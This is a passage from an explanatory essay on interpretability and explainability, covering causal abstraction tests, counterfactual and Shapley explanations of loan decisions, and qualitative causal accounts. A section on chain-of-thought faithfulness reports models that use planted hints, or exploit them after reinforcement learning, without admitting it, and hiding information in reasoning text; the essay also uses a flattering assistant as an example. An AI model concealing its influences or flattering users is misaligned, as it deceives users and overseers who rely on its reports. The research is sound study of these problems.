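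A network can answer every input correctly and still fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that answers all four combinations correctly. The hypothesis has two intermediate variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, for a total of 32 swaps. Six of the swaps give the wrong output, so the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%, and the network does not work quite as hypothesized.

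Intermediate scores are useful because a description can be partly true of a network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the score to measure how faithful a simple algorithm is to a network. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT was right in about 88% of test cases, and its internal steps partly matched those of the algorithm used to generate the correct answers. A simpler network, which was right in about 46% of cases, showed no such match.

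### Several mechanisms for one network

People who claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour usually imply that there is only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true and then excluding the case in which both are. Another is to look separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

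The team first searched for circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and found 85. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps in 535.8 ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. They then worked in the opposite direction, from two candidate algorithms to places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms had placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

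There is some evidence that a model with many tasks allows fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks do. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although there was no clear further drop after four functions. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

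Perhaps the tests were too lenient. A circuit that computes XOR on its own may not be the one the full network relies on, so researchers should also check whether the components they left out make a difference. This objection applies better to the 85 circuits than to the 159 placements, which had all passed an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues agree that stricter criteria could help, but they doubt that researchers can just choose the smallest circuit, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra component.

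One can also accept that a network has many valid explanations. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works. But the differences matter to someone who wants to know whether a lending network estimates an applicant's nationality in reaching its decision, because one valid explanation might include that step and another might not.

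### Translations that do the work themselves

Another problem for causal abstraction is the rule that translates activations into values. Networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers convert the activations into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates, and convert back. A training procedure finds the conversion that gives the best results, but researchers usually allow only linear conversions, such as rotations.

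Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. One assumption is that the activations in each layer still identify the input exactly. A sufficiently powerful conversion can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and choose activations that produce the matching output. We learn nothing about the network from the test, because the conversion itself carries out the algorithm.

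Their experiments show that this is also a practical problem. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and says that Kristi gave something to the other. The model has to supply the name Juana. With flexible conversions, a simple algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so they contained no mechanism for the task.

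Researchers can respond by allowing only linear conversions. With these, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. However, this restriction assumes that models represent concepts linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. Testing on new material seems a better safeguard because it needs no such assumption. Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible conversion on names absent from its training data, and its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect conversion exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new cases.

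*Parasite Features* (2026) makes the restriction to linear conversions look less safe by showing that even rotations can find features that the model does not use. Suppose a model chooses a singular or plural verb according to the number of its subject, while an extra neuron records the subject's gender but affects nothing. A rotation can pick out a direction halfway between that neuron and the direction for number. If a researcher swaps the value along this halfway direction between two sentences whose subjects differ in gender, she also changes the value along the direction for number. The verb may then change, which makes it look as if gender controlled the verb.

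Other researchers have tried to make the tests more rigorous or less ambitious. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) develops statistical guarantees for such scores that hold even if researchers choose their tests as they go and stop whenever they like. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares the interpretations of different networks instead of looking for the one true circuit, because circuits and conversions are not unique.

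This problem affects more than the reliability of one method, because Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to define what it means for a system to carry out a computation. Without limits on translation, their definition would imply that a network carries out every algorithm for its task, which is implausible. Philosophers have long had a similar worry that, with a free enough choice of translation, even a rock could count as running a program. An account of this kind therefore needs a principled limit on translations, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers do not have one yet.

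### Judging interpretability by its use

Some researchers have responded by judging methods by their usefulness instead of by whether they find the true mechanism. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for this approach in 2025. Many in the field had placed their hopes in sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features much as Anthropic's replacement model does. Nanda thought sparse autoencoders were useful in places but had not changed the field as expected, and that simpler techniques were good enough for tasks such as detecting harmful behaviour. His team came to favour methods that help with a concrete problem, and he regards interpretability as one of several safety tools.

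A major advantage of this standard is that a method can clearly fail it. Researchers can test whether a detector catches harmful requests that a simpler detector misses. Without a test like this, people can believe a persuasive story about a circuit for years. But a detector can be useful without revealing what causes the model's output. Geiger and colleagues describe a simple network in which a probe, a small model that reads information off the activations, finds information that has no effect on the output. Someone could still use that information to predict the output.

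Tools that change behaviour provide better evidence of causes. If suppressing a feature stops the over-agreeable assistant from praising bad plans, then the feature makes a difference to the praise, at least under that intervention. But this evidence can still mislead. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which critics argued that some interventions work by activating a dormant pathway that plays no part in the model's normal operation. Defenders replied that the resulting explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model. That is a fair defence of the tool, but those who make it concede that a successful intervention may not show why the model usually behaves as it does.

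### What an outsider can conclude

Suppose the company that makes the assistant announces that it has found the feature behind the flattery. If it suppressed the feature in the actual model and the flattery stopped, an outsider learns that the feature mattered in the conversations the company tested, but not whether other features can also produce flattery, why training produced this one, or whether the next version of the model will work the same way.

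How much weight the claim deserves depends on details that announcements often omit. The outsider would need to know how many prompts the researchers tried before they found a clear case, how often the predicted change occurred, whether they tested the explanation on new kinds of input, and whether they labelled the features before they saw the results of the interventions. Lindsey and colleagues report that they labelled the features first, and they disclose a success rate of roughly a quarter, so readers can judge their findings better than they could from the diagrams alone.

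Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want auditors, insurers and certifiers to rely on evidence about mechanisms. They suggest, for instance, that a regulator could inspect a model's circuits to confirm that its decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account fails under scrutiny. They concede that current methods need a lot of expert labour and do not yet scale to the most advanced models.

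Their proposal faces a more serious obstacle because one network can contain several mechanisms. A lender could truthfully show an auditor a circuit that reproduces its decisions without using ethnicity, while another part of the same network does use it. The auditor could guard against this without knowing anything about the mechanism, by submitting applications that differ only in entries that reveal ethnicity, such as the applicant's name, and comparing the decisions.

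## Explainability as an account of particular outputs

A system is explainable if an account is available of why it produced a particular output, such as the refusal of one loan. Many of these accounts compare nearly identical cases, as the auditor did with pairs of applications. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) point out in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that even an interpretable formula may not be explainable, because its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson until a person or program turns them into reasons.

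Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. The makers of a self-driving car could justify a stop for a pedestrian as lawful and safe without explaining what made the car stop. An explanation that a program generates after a decision may also misrepresent the decision's causes. Researchers therefore ask how faithful an explanation is, meaning how accurately it identifies the factors that produced the output.

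### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the result they wanted. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. This could help the applicant understand the decision, contest it if the recorded income is wrong, or improve their chances next time. The lender can provide this explanation without publishing its model. The EU's highest court has since looked favourably on information of this kind.

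The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find it, a program keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. λ sets the weight given to reaching the needed score, and the program raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

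In the invented bank's model, the target is a score of 1 or higher. The refused applicant's score would rise from −0.1 to 1.9 with no missed payment, and to exactly 1 with either an income of 5,200 euros instead of 3,000 or 7.5 years at the address instead of two. All three statements are true, and d determines which one the applicant hears.

Euros and missed payments have no common unit, so someone has to decide how to compare them. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the entry's typical deviation from the median in the data, and adding up the results. Suppose the typical deviation is 1,000 euros for income and one for missed payments. The extra 2,200 euros then count as 2.2 and the missed payment as 1, so the bank would mention the missed payment in its letter. If incomes in the bank's records had a typical deviation of 4,000 euros, the extra income would count as only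 0.55, and the bank would tell the applicant to earn more. The measure also can't be calculated if more than half of the borrowers have never missed a payment, because the typical deviation is then zero.

Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their own experiments. They trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual was an exam score of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4. With the distance they recommend, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. The experiment also showed that counterfactuals can expose bias. The network had learned a bias against Black students,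 and their counterfactuals revealed it by including a change of race to white.

A true counterfactual can still be bad advice. Suppose the refused applicant finds a job that pays 5,200 euros but has to move house for it. The years at the current address drop to zero, the score is 0.6, and the bank refuses again. Wachter and colleagues knowingly leave out such connections between entries. They argue that accurate causal models of people's lives are very hard to build, and that treating the entries as independent makes sense for someone checking a record for errors. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one.

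### Shapley values

Instead of describing a change that would reverse the decision, an attribution method divides the score among the applicant's entries. The most popular methods use the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it shares out a cost among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a simple version that compares the applicant with one other case, the baseline. One starts with the baseline's entries, replaces them one at a time with the applicant's, and records how the score changes at each step. An entry's share is its average effect over all possible orders:

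share of entry i = sum over all S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In this formula, n is the number of entries, S is any set of entries that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the score when the entries in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the baseline. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the entries in which exactly those in S come before i.

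Suppose the baseline is an approved applicant who earns 3,000 euros, has missed no payments and has lived at the same address for five years. This applicant scores 2.5, 2.6 points more than the refused applicant. Income contributes nothing to the gap. The missed payment lowers the refused applicant's score by 2 points relative to the baseline, and the shorter time at the address lowers it by 0.6.

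The order in which the entries are changed makes no difference here because the formula adds a separate term for each entry. It would matter at a bank that subtracted 2 points only from people who both earned less than 4,000 euros and had missed a payment. Starting from a baseline person to whom neither applied, the score would drop only when the second of these entries changed, so that entry would be assigned the full −2. The Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns −1 to each entry.

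The shares always add up to the gap from the baseline, which makes them look like an objective breakdown of the decision. But the bank could just as well have compared the refused applicant with another approved customer:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 euros, none missed, 5 years | 2.5 | 0 | −2 | −0.6 |
| 6,000 euros, one missed, 2 years | 1.4 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

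When the higher earner is the baseline, income gets the entire share of the refusal and the missed payment gets 0, although clearing the missed payment alone would have secured the loan. A share of 0 means that the applicant matches the baseline on that entry, not that the entry is unimportant. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar case, in which a person's height and weight get shares of 0 because both are average. It also describes choosing a suitable baseline as difficult.

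Averaging the results over many baselines avoids dependence on a single customer, but someone still has to choose the group of baselines. Other versions fill in the missing entries with values that usually accompany the known ones. These can give a share to an entry the model never uses, if it is correlated with one the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten inputs. They point out that such a result could lead an auditor to think wrongly that a model relies on a forbidden characteristic. Supporters of Shapley values often cite a proof that no other method has certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the proof does little to determine the shares, because v can be defined in many ways, each leading to different shares.

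### Disagreement and manipulation

A bank could use this freedom to avoid an argument. Suppose it suspects that its record of the missed payment is wrong. If it compares the applicant with the higher earner, every number in its letter will be correct, but missed payments will get a share of zero and the applicant will have no reason to check the record.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that people who dispute decisions should expect this problem. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, but a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and the lender picks the method, its settings and the comparison data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, they shifted almost all the attribution from one feature to another by comparing a person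 with everybody instead of with one group. On a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person and no principled way to choose among them.

The lender also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on diabetes data. The models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their Shapley values could differ even when the predictions agreed. The choice of model is especially hard to police, because an outsider would struggle to show that one of two equally accurate models was the wrong one.

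People acting in good faith face the same confusion. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that six explanation methods, compared on four datasets, often contradicted each other. In interviews for the paper, 84% of practitioners said they had come across such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. This is too strong if it means there are no facts to report. All three counterfactuals and both rows of the table are true of the loan model, but they answer different questions, and the applicant cannot tell which question the bank chose or why. A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by fixing the method and the baseline in advance, although it would then have to defend its own choice. Either way, Bordt and colleagues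 are right that an examiner who can submit test cases should use them to test the decisions directly and ignore explanations the lender designed.

Retraining is another source of conflict. If two features carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, equally good models can rely mainly on one or the other. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that in this situation no ranking of features by importance can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. In their credit example, a lender could retrain a model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and find that income ranks first about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. They found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

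These rankings describe a whole model, not single decisions, and an applicant may care only about the model the bank used. The result matters more to a regulator who takes a ranking to show how the bank lends. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves some features tied.

### What an attribution leaves open

An applicant cannot safely infer from a positive share for income that earning more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for neural networks and other flexible models in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose a score depends only on income. The baseline customer earns 1,000 euros and scores 0, while the applicant earns 3,000 and scores 2, so the share of income is 2. A raise would help if the score rises steadily with income, but it would hurt if the score climbs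 to 3 at an income of 2,000 and falls from there. The share is the same in both cases because it depends on the scores at the two incomes, not on whether the score is rising or falling at 3,000.

The theorem applies to any method that has two properties. Its shares must add up to the gap from the baseline, and when features do not interact, each must get the share it would get by itself. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes of the score along a straight path from the baseline. For any share and any behaviour near the applicant, some sufficiently flexible model combines the two. If people have to judge from the share alone whether the score is rising or falling, their success is therefore limited:

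lowest success rate for rising scores + lowest success rate for falling scores ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the share and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½, which is already the maximum.

This describes the worst case, and real models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and checked how well the methods predicted the effect of raising or lowering a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that use only the slope near the input could do better on tabular data, but on images every method performed at about chance level.

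Linear models such as the bank's formula are an exception. A reader who knows that the formula is linear can divide the share of −2 by the difference of one missed payment to recover the weight for missed payments. The reader cannot recover the weight for income this way, because its share is 0 and there was no difference to divide by. For more flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question and running the model many times with altered inputs. Applicants usually cannot do this, so they benefit only if the lender or an auditor does it for them.

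Later work extends the problem to counterfactuals and identifies a way to avoid it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might decide in other cases more than the decision alone does. They prove that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, roughly any smooth curve or surface. For example, learning that the bank would lend to the applicant at 5,200 euros does not settle what it would do at 5,300. Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions.

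The same explanations become informative if the recipient knows that the score cannot change too abruptly, or that the tree has only a few levels. A lender could make its letters more useful by including a checked guarantee about the model, such as a limit on how much the score can change with each extra 100 euros of income. An applicant who only wants to know about the case of 5,200 euros does not need the guarantee, because the counterfactual already covers it.

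### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their answers in words, but their explanations can be false. Claude, for example, described adding 36 and 59 by the method taught in schools, which was not the method it had used. A chain of thought also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as an interpretability technique. Among medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

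Researchers usually test such accounts by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought admits it:

faithfulness rate = chains that admit the hint's influence ÷ answers that the hint changed

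Turpin and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2023. Their biasing features changed models' answers, but no chain of thought mentioned them. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this counts against the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain of thought.

Anthropic's researchers ran the best-known version of the test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. In a related experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning learned to exploit hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

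Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions, and found much higher rates, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model. Rates also varied with the kind of hint, and outputs mentioned a user's opinion as an influence in only 53.9% of cases. The rates depend partly on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. None of these figures measures the faithfulness of language models in general.

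Young also found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. This gap matters for whether developers should publish reasoning text, because a user who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements. Young suggests that models systematically suppress them, but a simpler possibility is that answers are summaries and leave out a great deal.

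In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of 1,908 ordinary trials, but when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta infers that the models see the hints and deliberately leave them out.

The evidence is too weak for that. The 20.7% figure covers all the trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one of these, a question about what GDP stands for came with a tag that marked a wrong answer as verified. The model answered correctly without mentioning the tag, which is no more unfaithful than a student not mentioning a classmate's bad suggestion. A model that says it noticed a hint also hasn't admitted that the hint influenced it, and Mehta concedes that the question itself may have prompted the answer. The published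 counts also conflict, because a model supposedly followed a hint and then denied noticing it in 317 trials, but the other figures leave room for only about 33 denials.

Mehta's tests of ways to make models more open are more useful. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100% in the main experiment, but models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that had none. Some of these may not be false alarms, because Mehta's program searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", which could also appear in a reply saying that there were no hints. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and models followed the misleading hints more often, although Mehta did not match the questions across conditions.

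Mehta compared seven kinds of hint and found that models most often followed hints about what a user believed, choosing the wrong answer 45.5% of the time. The over-agreeable assistant is in a similar situation. If its chain of thought does not mention the remark about a year of work, the user has little reason to conclude that the remark had no effect.

Omitting a cause, however, is different from inventing one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that incompleteness accounts for part of the apparent unfaithfulness. A chain can leave out the hint and still contain real steps towards the answer. The omission is serious for a reader looking for hidden influences, but less so for one checking a calculation.

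*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models, is more hopeful. Its experiments suggest that chains of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR recommends treating the chain as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as an account of the model's reasoning. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but if a problem is too long to solve without notes, the intermediate results have to appear in the text. According to PulseAugur's summary of the study, *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, models were almost always faithful when the task required a chain of thought, and a detector could identify the use of clues with high accuracy even when the chain was unfaithful.

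These findings are compatible with the low rates in the hint tests, because most planted hints are easy to use. They also suggest checking whether a task depends on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes and seeing whether the answer changed. Young notes that the effect varied a lot between tasks. If such changes alter the answer, the text is at least part of the cause. The text could still be hard to interpret, since other researchers have shown that models can encode information in a chain of thought in ways that people do not notice.

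### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help people make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who judged whether cases were risky. In 3,735 reviews, participants saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in missing entries. All the explanations used the same layout, with a bar chart of the shares and a written list of reasons.

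None of the eight versions reliably made participants more accurate. The odds ratios, which are the odds of a correct decision with the explanation divided by the odds without it, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and none of the ratios was clearly different from 1. But several versions made participants more confident, and three of them raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half.

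Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. Their results are consistent with that concern but don't confirm it, because participants who saw explanations were not reliably less accurate either. A direct test would measure whether explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong score. The estimates are also imprecise. For the version with the best result, the plausible range for the odds ratio is roughly 0.8 to 1.7, so the experiment cannot rule out a worthwhile improvement.

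The study is stronger evidence against some common ways of judging explanations. Participants were less confident when they saw explanations that concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume that people prefer these. Measures of how well an explanation matched the model did not predict whether people found it clear or felt sure of their decision. A high score on these measures therefore does not show that an explanation helps its users.

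The participants were reviewing other people's cases, with a model's score to guide them. A refused applicant has different uses for an explanation, such as finding a wrong entry in the bank's records or deciding what to change before applying again. An explanation that doesn't improve a fraud analyst's accuracy could still help the applicant do both.

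## Qualitative accounts of cause and effect

A loan applicant may hear from a friend at the bank that missed payments count heavily against an application, and that a higher income and a settled address help. She does not know the formula or what would have reversed the decision in her case, but she knows some of what causes the bank's decisions and can act on it.

A qualitative causal account is a statement of which factors influence a behaviour, in which direction and under what conditions, without a full mechanism or exact numbers. It may also indicate roughly how much a factor matters, if only by comparison, for example that one missed payment affects a loan decision more than one more year at the same address. The conditions can be as important as the directions. Vaassen imagines a government recruitment system that rejects everyone without a university degree, unless they score above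 150 on an IQ test and can show that they are unwilling to believe conspiracy theories. An applicant without a degree who was told only that a high IQ score helps would not know that the score is not enough on its own.

### Signs in place of numbers

The computer scientist Michael Wellman developed a formal version of qualitative accounts of cause and effect in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990). An ordinary Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with a table of exact probabilities for each factor. Wellman replaced the tables with a plus, a minus or a question mark on each arrow.

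The simplest definition, in Wellman's *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, an early paper that went online in 2013, covers factors with only two values, such as high and low. Factor a positively influences factor b if

Pr(b high | a high, x) ≥ Pr(b high | a low, x), for every x

where x is any combination of values of the other factors. In words, a high b is at least as probable when a is high as when a is low, whatever else is the case. For factors with many values, such as income, raising a must make it at least as probable that b exceeds any given level.

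Because a plus sign must hold "for every x", a single kind of applicant whom a raise would hurt is enough to refute it. A factor that never has any effect satisfies the definition, so a useful account has to add that the factor sometimes makes a difference. The definition also compares probabilities, not the results of interventions, so the signs describe causes only if the network's arrows do. If someone drew the network without the applicants' payment records, for example, the yellow sticker on the folders of bad payers would get a minus sign, although removing it would help nobody.

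In the bank's model, income gets a plus, missed payments a minus and years at the address a plus. Signs along a path multiply. Suppose that losing a job makes a missed payment more likely, which makes approval less likely. If the lost job affects approval only in this way, then

change in Pr(approval) = change in Pr(missed payment) × effect of a missed payment on Pr(approval)

For example, if losing a job raises the probability of a missed payment from 0.1 to 0.4, and a missed payment lowers the probability of approval from 0.7 to 0.2, then losing a job changes the probability of approval by 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 through missed payments. One can tell that this change is negative without the numbers, because the first effect is positive and the second is negative.

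### When the signs conflict

Job loss also reduces income, which gives a second path to refusal. Both paths are negative, so the total effect is negative. But if one path is positive and the other negative, the total gets a question mark. For example, a better-paid job in another town raises the applicant's income but resets her years at the address to zero. In the bank's formula, moving lowers the score of someone with two years at the same address by 0.4 points, which a raise of 800 euros a month would cancel. Nobody could work out that figure from the signs alone, or tell whether a raise would make up for another missed payment, which would take at least 4,000 euros a month.

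*Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013) explains that one such conflict can leave most of a large network ambiguous, because the question mark spreads to other factors as the signs are combined. According to Liu and Wellman's *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013), a question mark can arise in two ways. Sometimes the signs leave out numbers that would have settled the matter, as with the job in another town. Analysts can then put numbers back a few at a time until the answer is clear, although in the worst case this is no easier than doing the whole calculation numerically. In other cases the influence changes direction with the circumstances, so analysts need to state them. Wellman's notation allows this with claims of the form "a positively influences b, given y", which do not specify what happens when y does not hold.

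Signs can still rule out many options. In Wellman's main example, a doctor can test a patient for a disease and can treat it, but the treatment may have side effects and the test carries its own risks. Combining the decision to test with the possible rules for treatment gives eight strategies, including pointless ones such as testing and then treating the patient whatever the result. Wellman eliminated five of the eight without using any numbers. The remaining three were to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat only if the result is positive.

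People often want to reason from a behaviour back to its causes, but the signs are less reliable in that direction. *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (Carter, 2022) shows that when a positively influences b, b must also positively influence a if the factors have two values, but not always if they have more. Most researchers had assumed for decades that this symmetry always held. Suppose a tank's temperature is between 0 and 10, and a probe measures it perfectly except for an occasional fault, when it gives a random reading between 5 and 10. Hotter tanks tend to give higher readings. But a reading of 4.5 must be correct, while a reading of 8 could come from a faulty probe on a tank at 2. The higher reading therefore makes a temperature below 4 more probable.

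### Choosing the level of detail

The applicant loses information when she has signs without numbers, but in other cases leaving out detail improves an explanation. The philosopher Stephen Yablo came up with the example of the bird that pecks at anything red, which showed why "crimson" can be a misleading description of a cause. He argues that causes should be proportional to their effects, containing everything the effect needed and nothing more. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* compares candidate causes by whether one "screens off" another, meaning that the effect would still have happened if the first had occurred without the second. The bird would have pecked at a red target that was not crimson, so redness screens off crimsonness and is the better candidate.

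Detail about physical parts can be unnecessary in the same way. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* repeats Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that will not go into a round hole. The exact physical configuration of the peg and the hole could explain this, but countless other configurations with the same shapes would not have fitted either. Similarly, someone who asks why an assistant praised a bad plan might learn more from "the user said it took a year" than from a list of activations, if many different patterns of activation would have led to the same praise.

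Yablo holds that a causal claim with the wrong amount of detail is false, which seems too strict. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2012 that X being 3 can cause Y to be 6 even if Y would also be 6 when X is 22. By the same reasoning, an income of 3,000 euros can be a cause of a refusal even if the bank would also have refused at 2,900. Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) accepts the objection and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim can be faulty because it asserts a dependence that does not exist, as when someone claims that the bird pecks at any coloured target, or because it omits one that does. "The crimson caused the pecking" has only the second fault, so it is true but less informative than it could be.

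Another objection is that a preference for coarse causes has no natural stopping point. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that the pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with electricity. "A red target, or food, or a tickle, or a current" covers more of the cases in which the pigeon pecks, but it is a worse explanation. Some philosophers reply that good causes must correspond to natural groupings, but it is hard to say what makes a grouping natural. Woodward's later, more modest view is that proportionality can justify a coarse description but does not require one, which is all that a defender of qualitative accounts needs.

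In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes that a coarse factor can stand in for the details it summarizes if, once its value is fixed, those details make no further difference to the effect. Temperature meets this condition for the pressure of a gas. At a given temperature, the molecules can move in countless different ways, and to a first approximation the pressure stays the same.

Total cholesterol is a bad choice of causal factor. Dong (2022) explains in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that one of its two main components raises the risk of heart disease and the other protects against it. Two patients with the same total can therefore face very different risks, and a trial that lowers the total in one way does not show what lowering it in another way would do. A tester could make the same mistake with the over-agreeable assistant. Suppose anxious messages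 make it more flattering and angry ones make it less so. "Emotional messages" would then be a bad choice of factor, because the effect would depend on which emotions happened to be common in the test. The tester should separate anxiety from anger, but may not need finer distinctions than that.

### Describing a system by its goals

Someone playing chess against a computer can often predict its moves without knowing anything about its code, by asking what a good player who wanted to win would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs and goals to a system and predicting that it will do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true.

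In Dennett's *True Believers*, an Earthling and a Martian compete to predict what will happen after a woman asks her husband on the phone to pick up wine on his way home. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with a bottle in it. The Martian calculates the movement of every particle and makes the same prediction, but cannot see how the Earthling did it with so little information. The Earthling's method works because the husband would bring the wine whichever route he drove and whichever shop he used. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* describes such patterns as "absorbing physical perturbations and variations".

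This makes goals good candidates for proportional causes. Yablo borrows W. V. Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to be there. Many different brain states could amount to that desire, and they may have nothing else in common that an anatomist could describe. The desire is then the simplest thing that all the jumps have in common.

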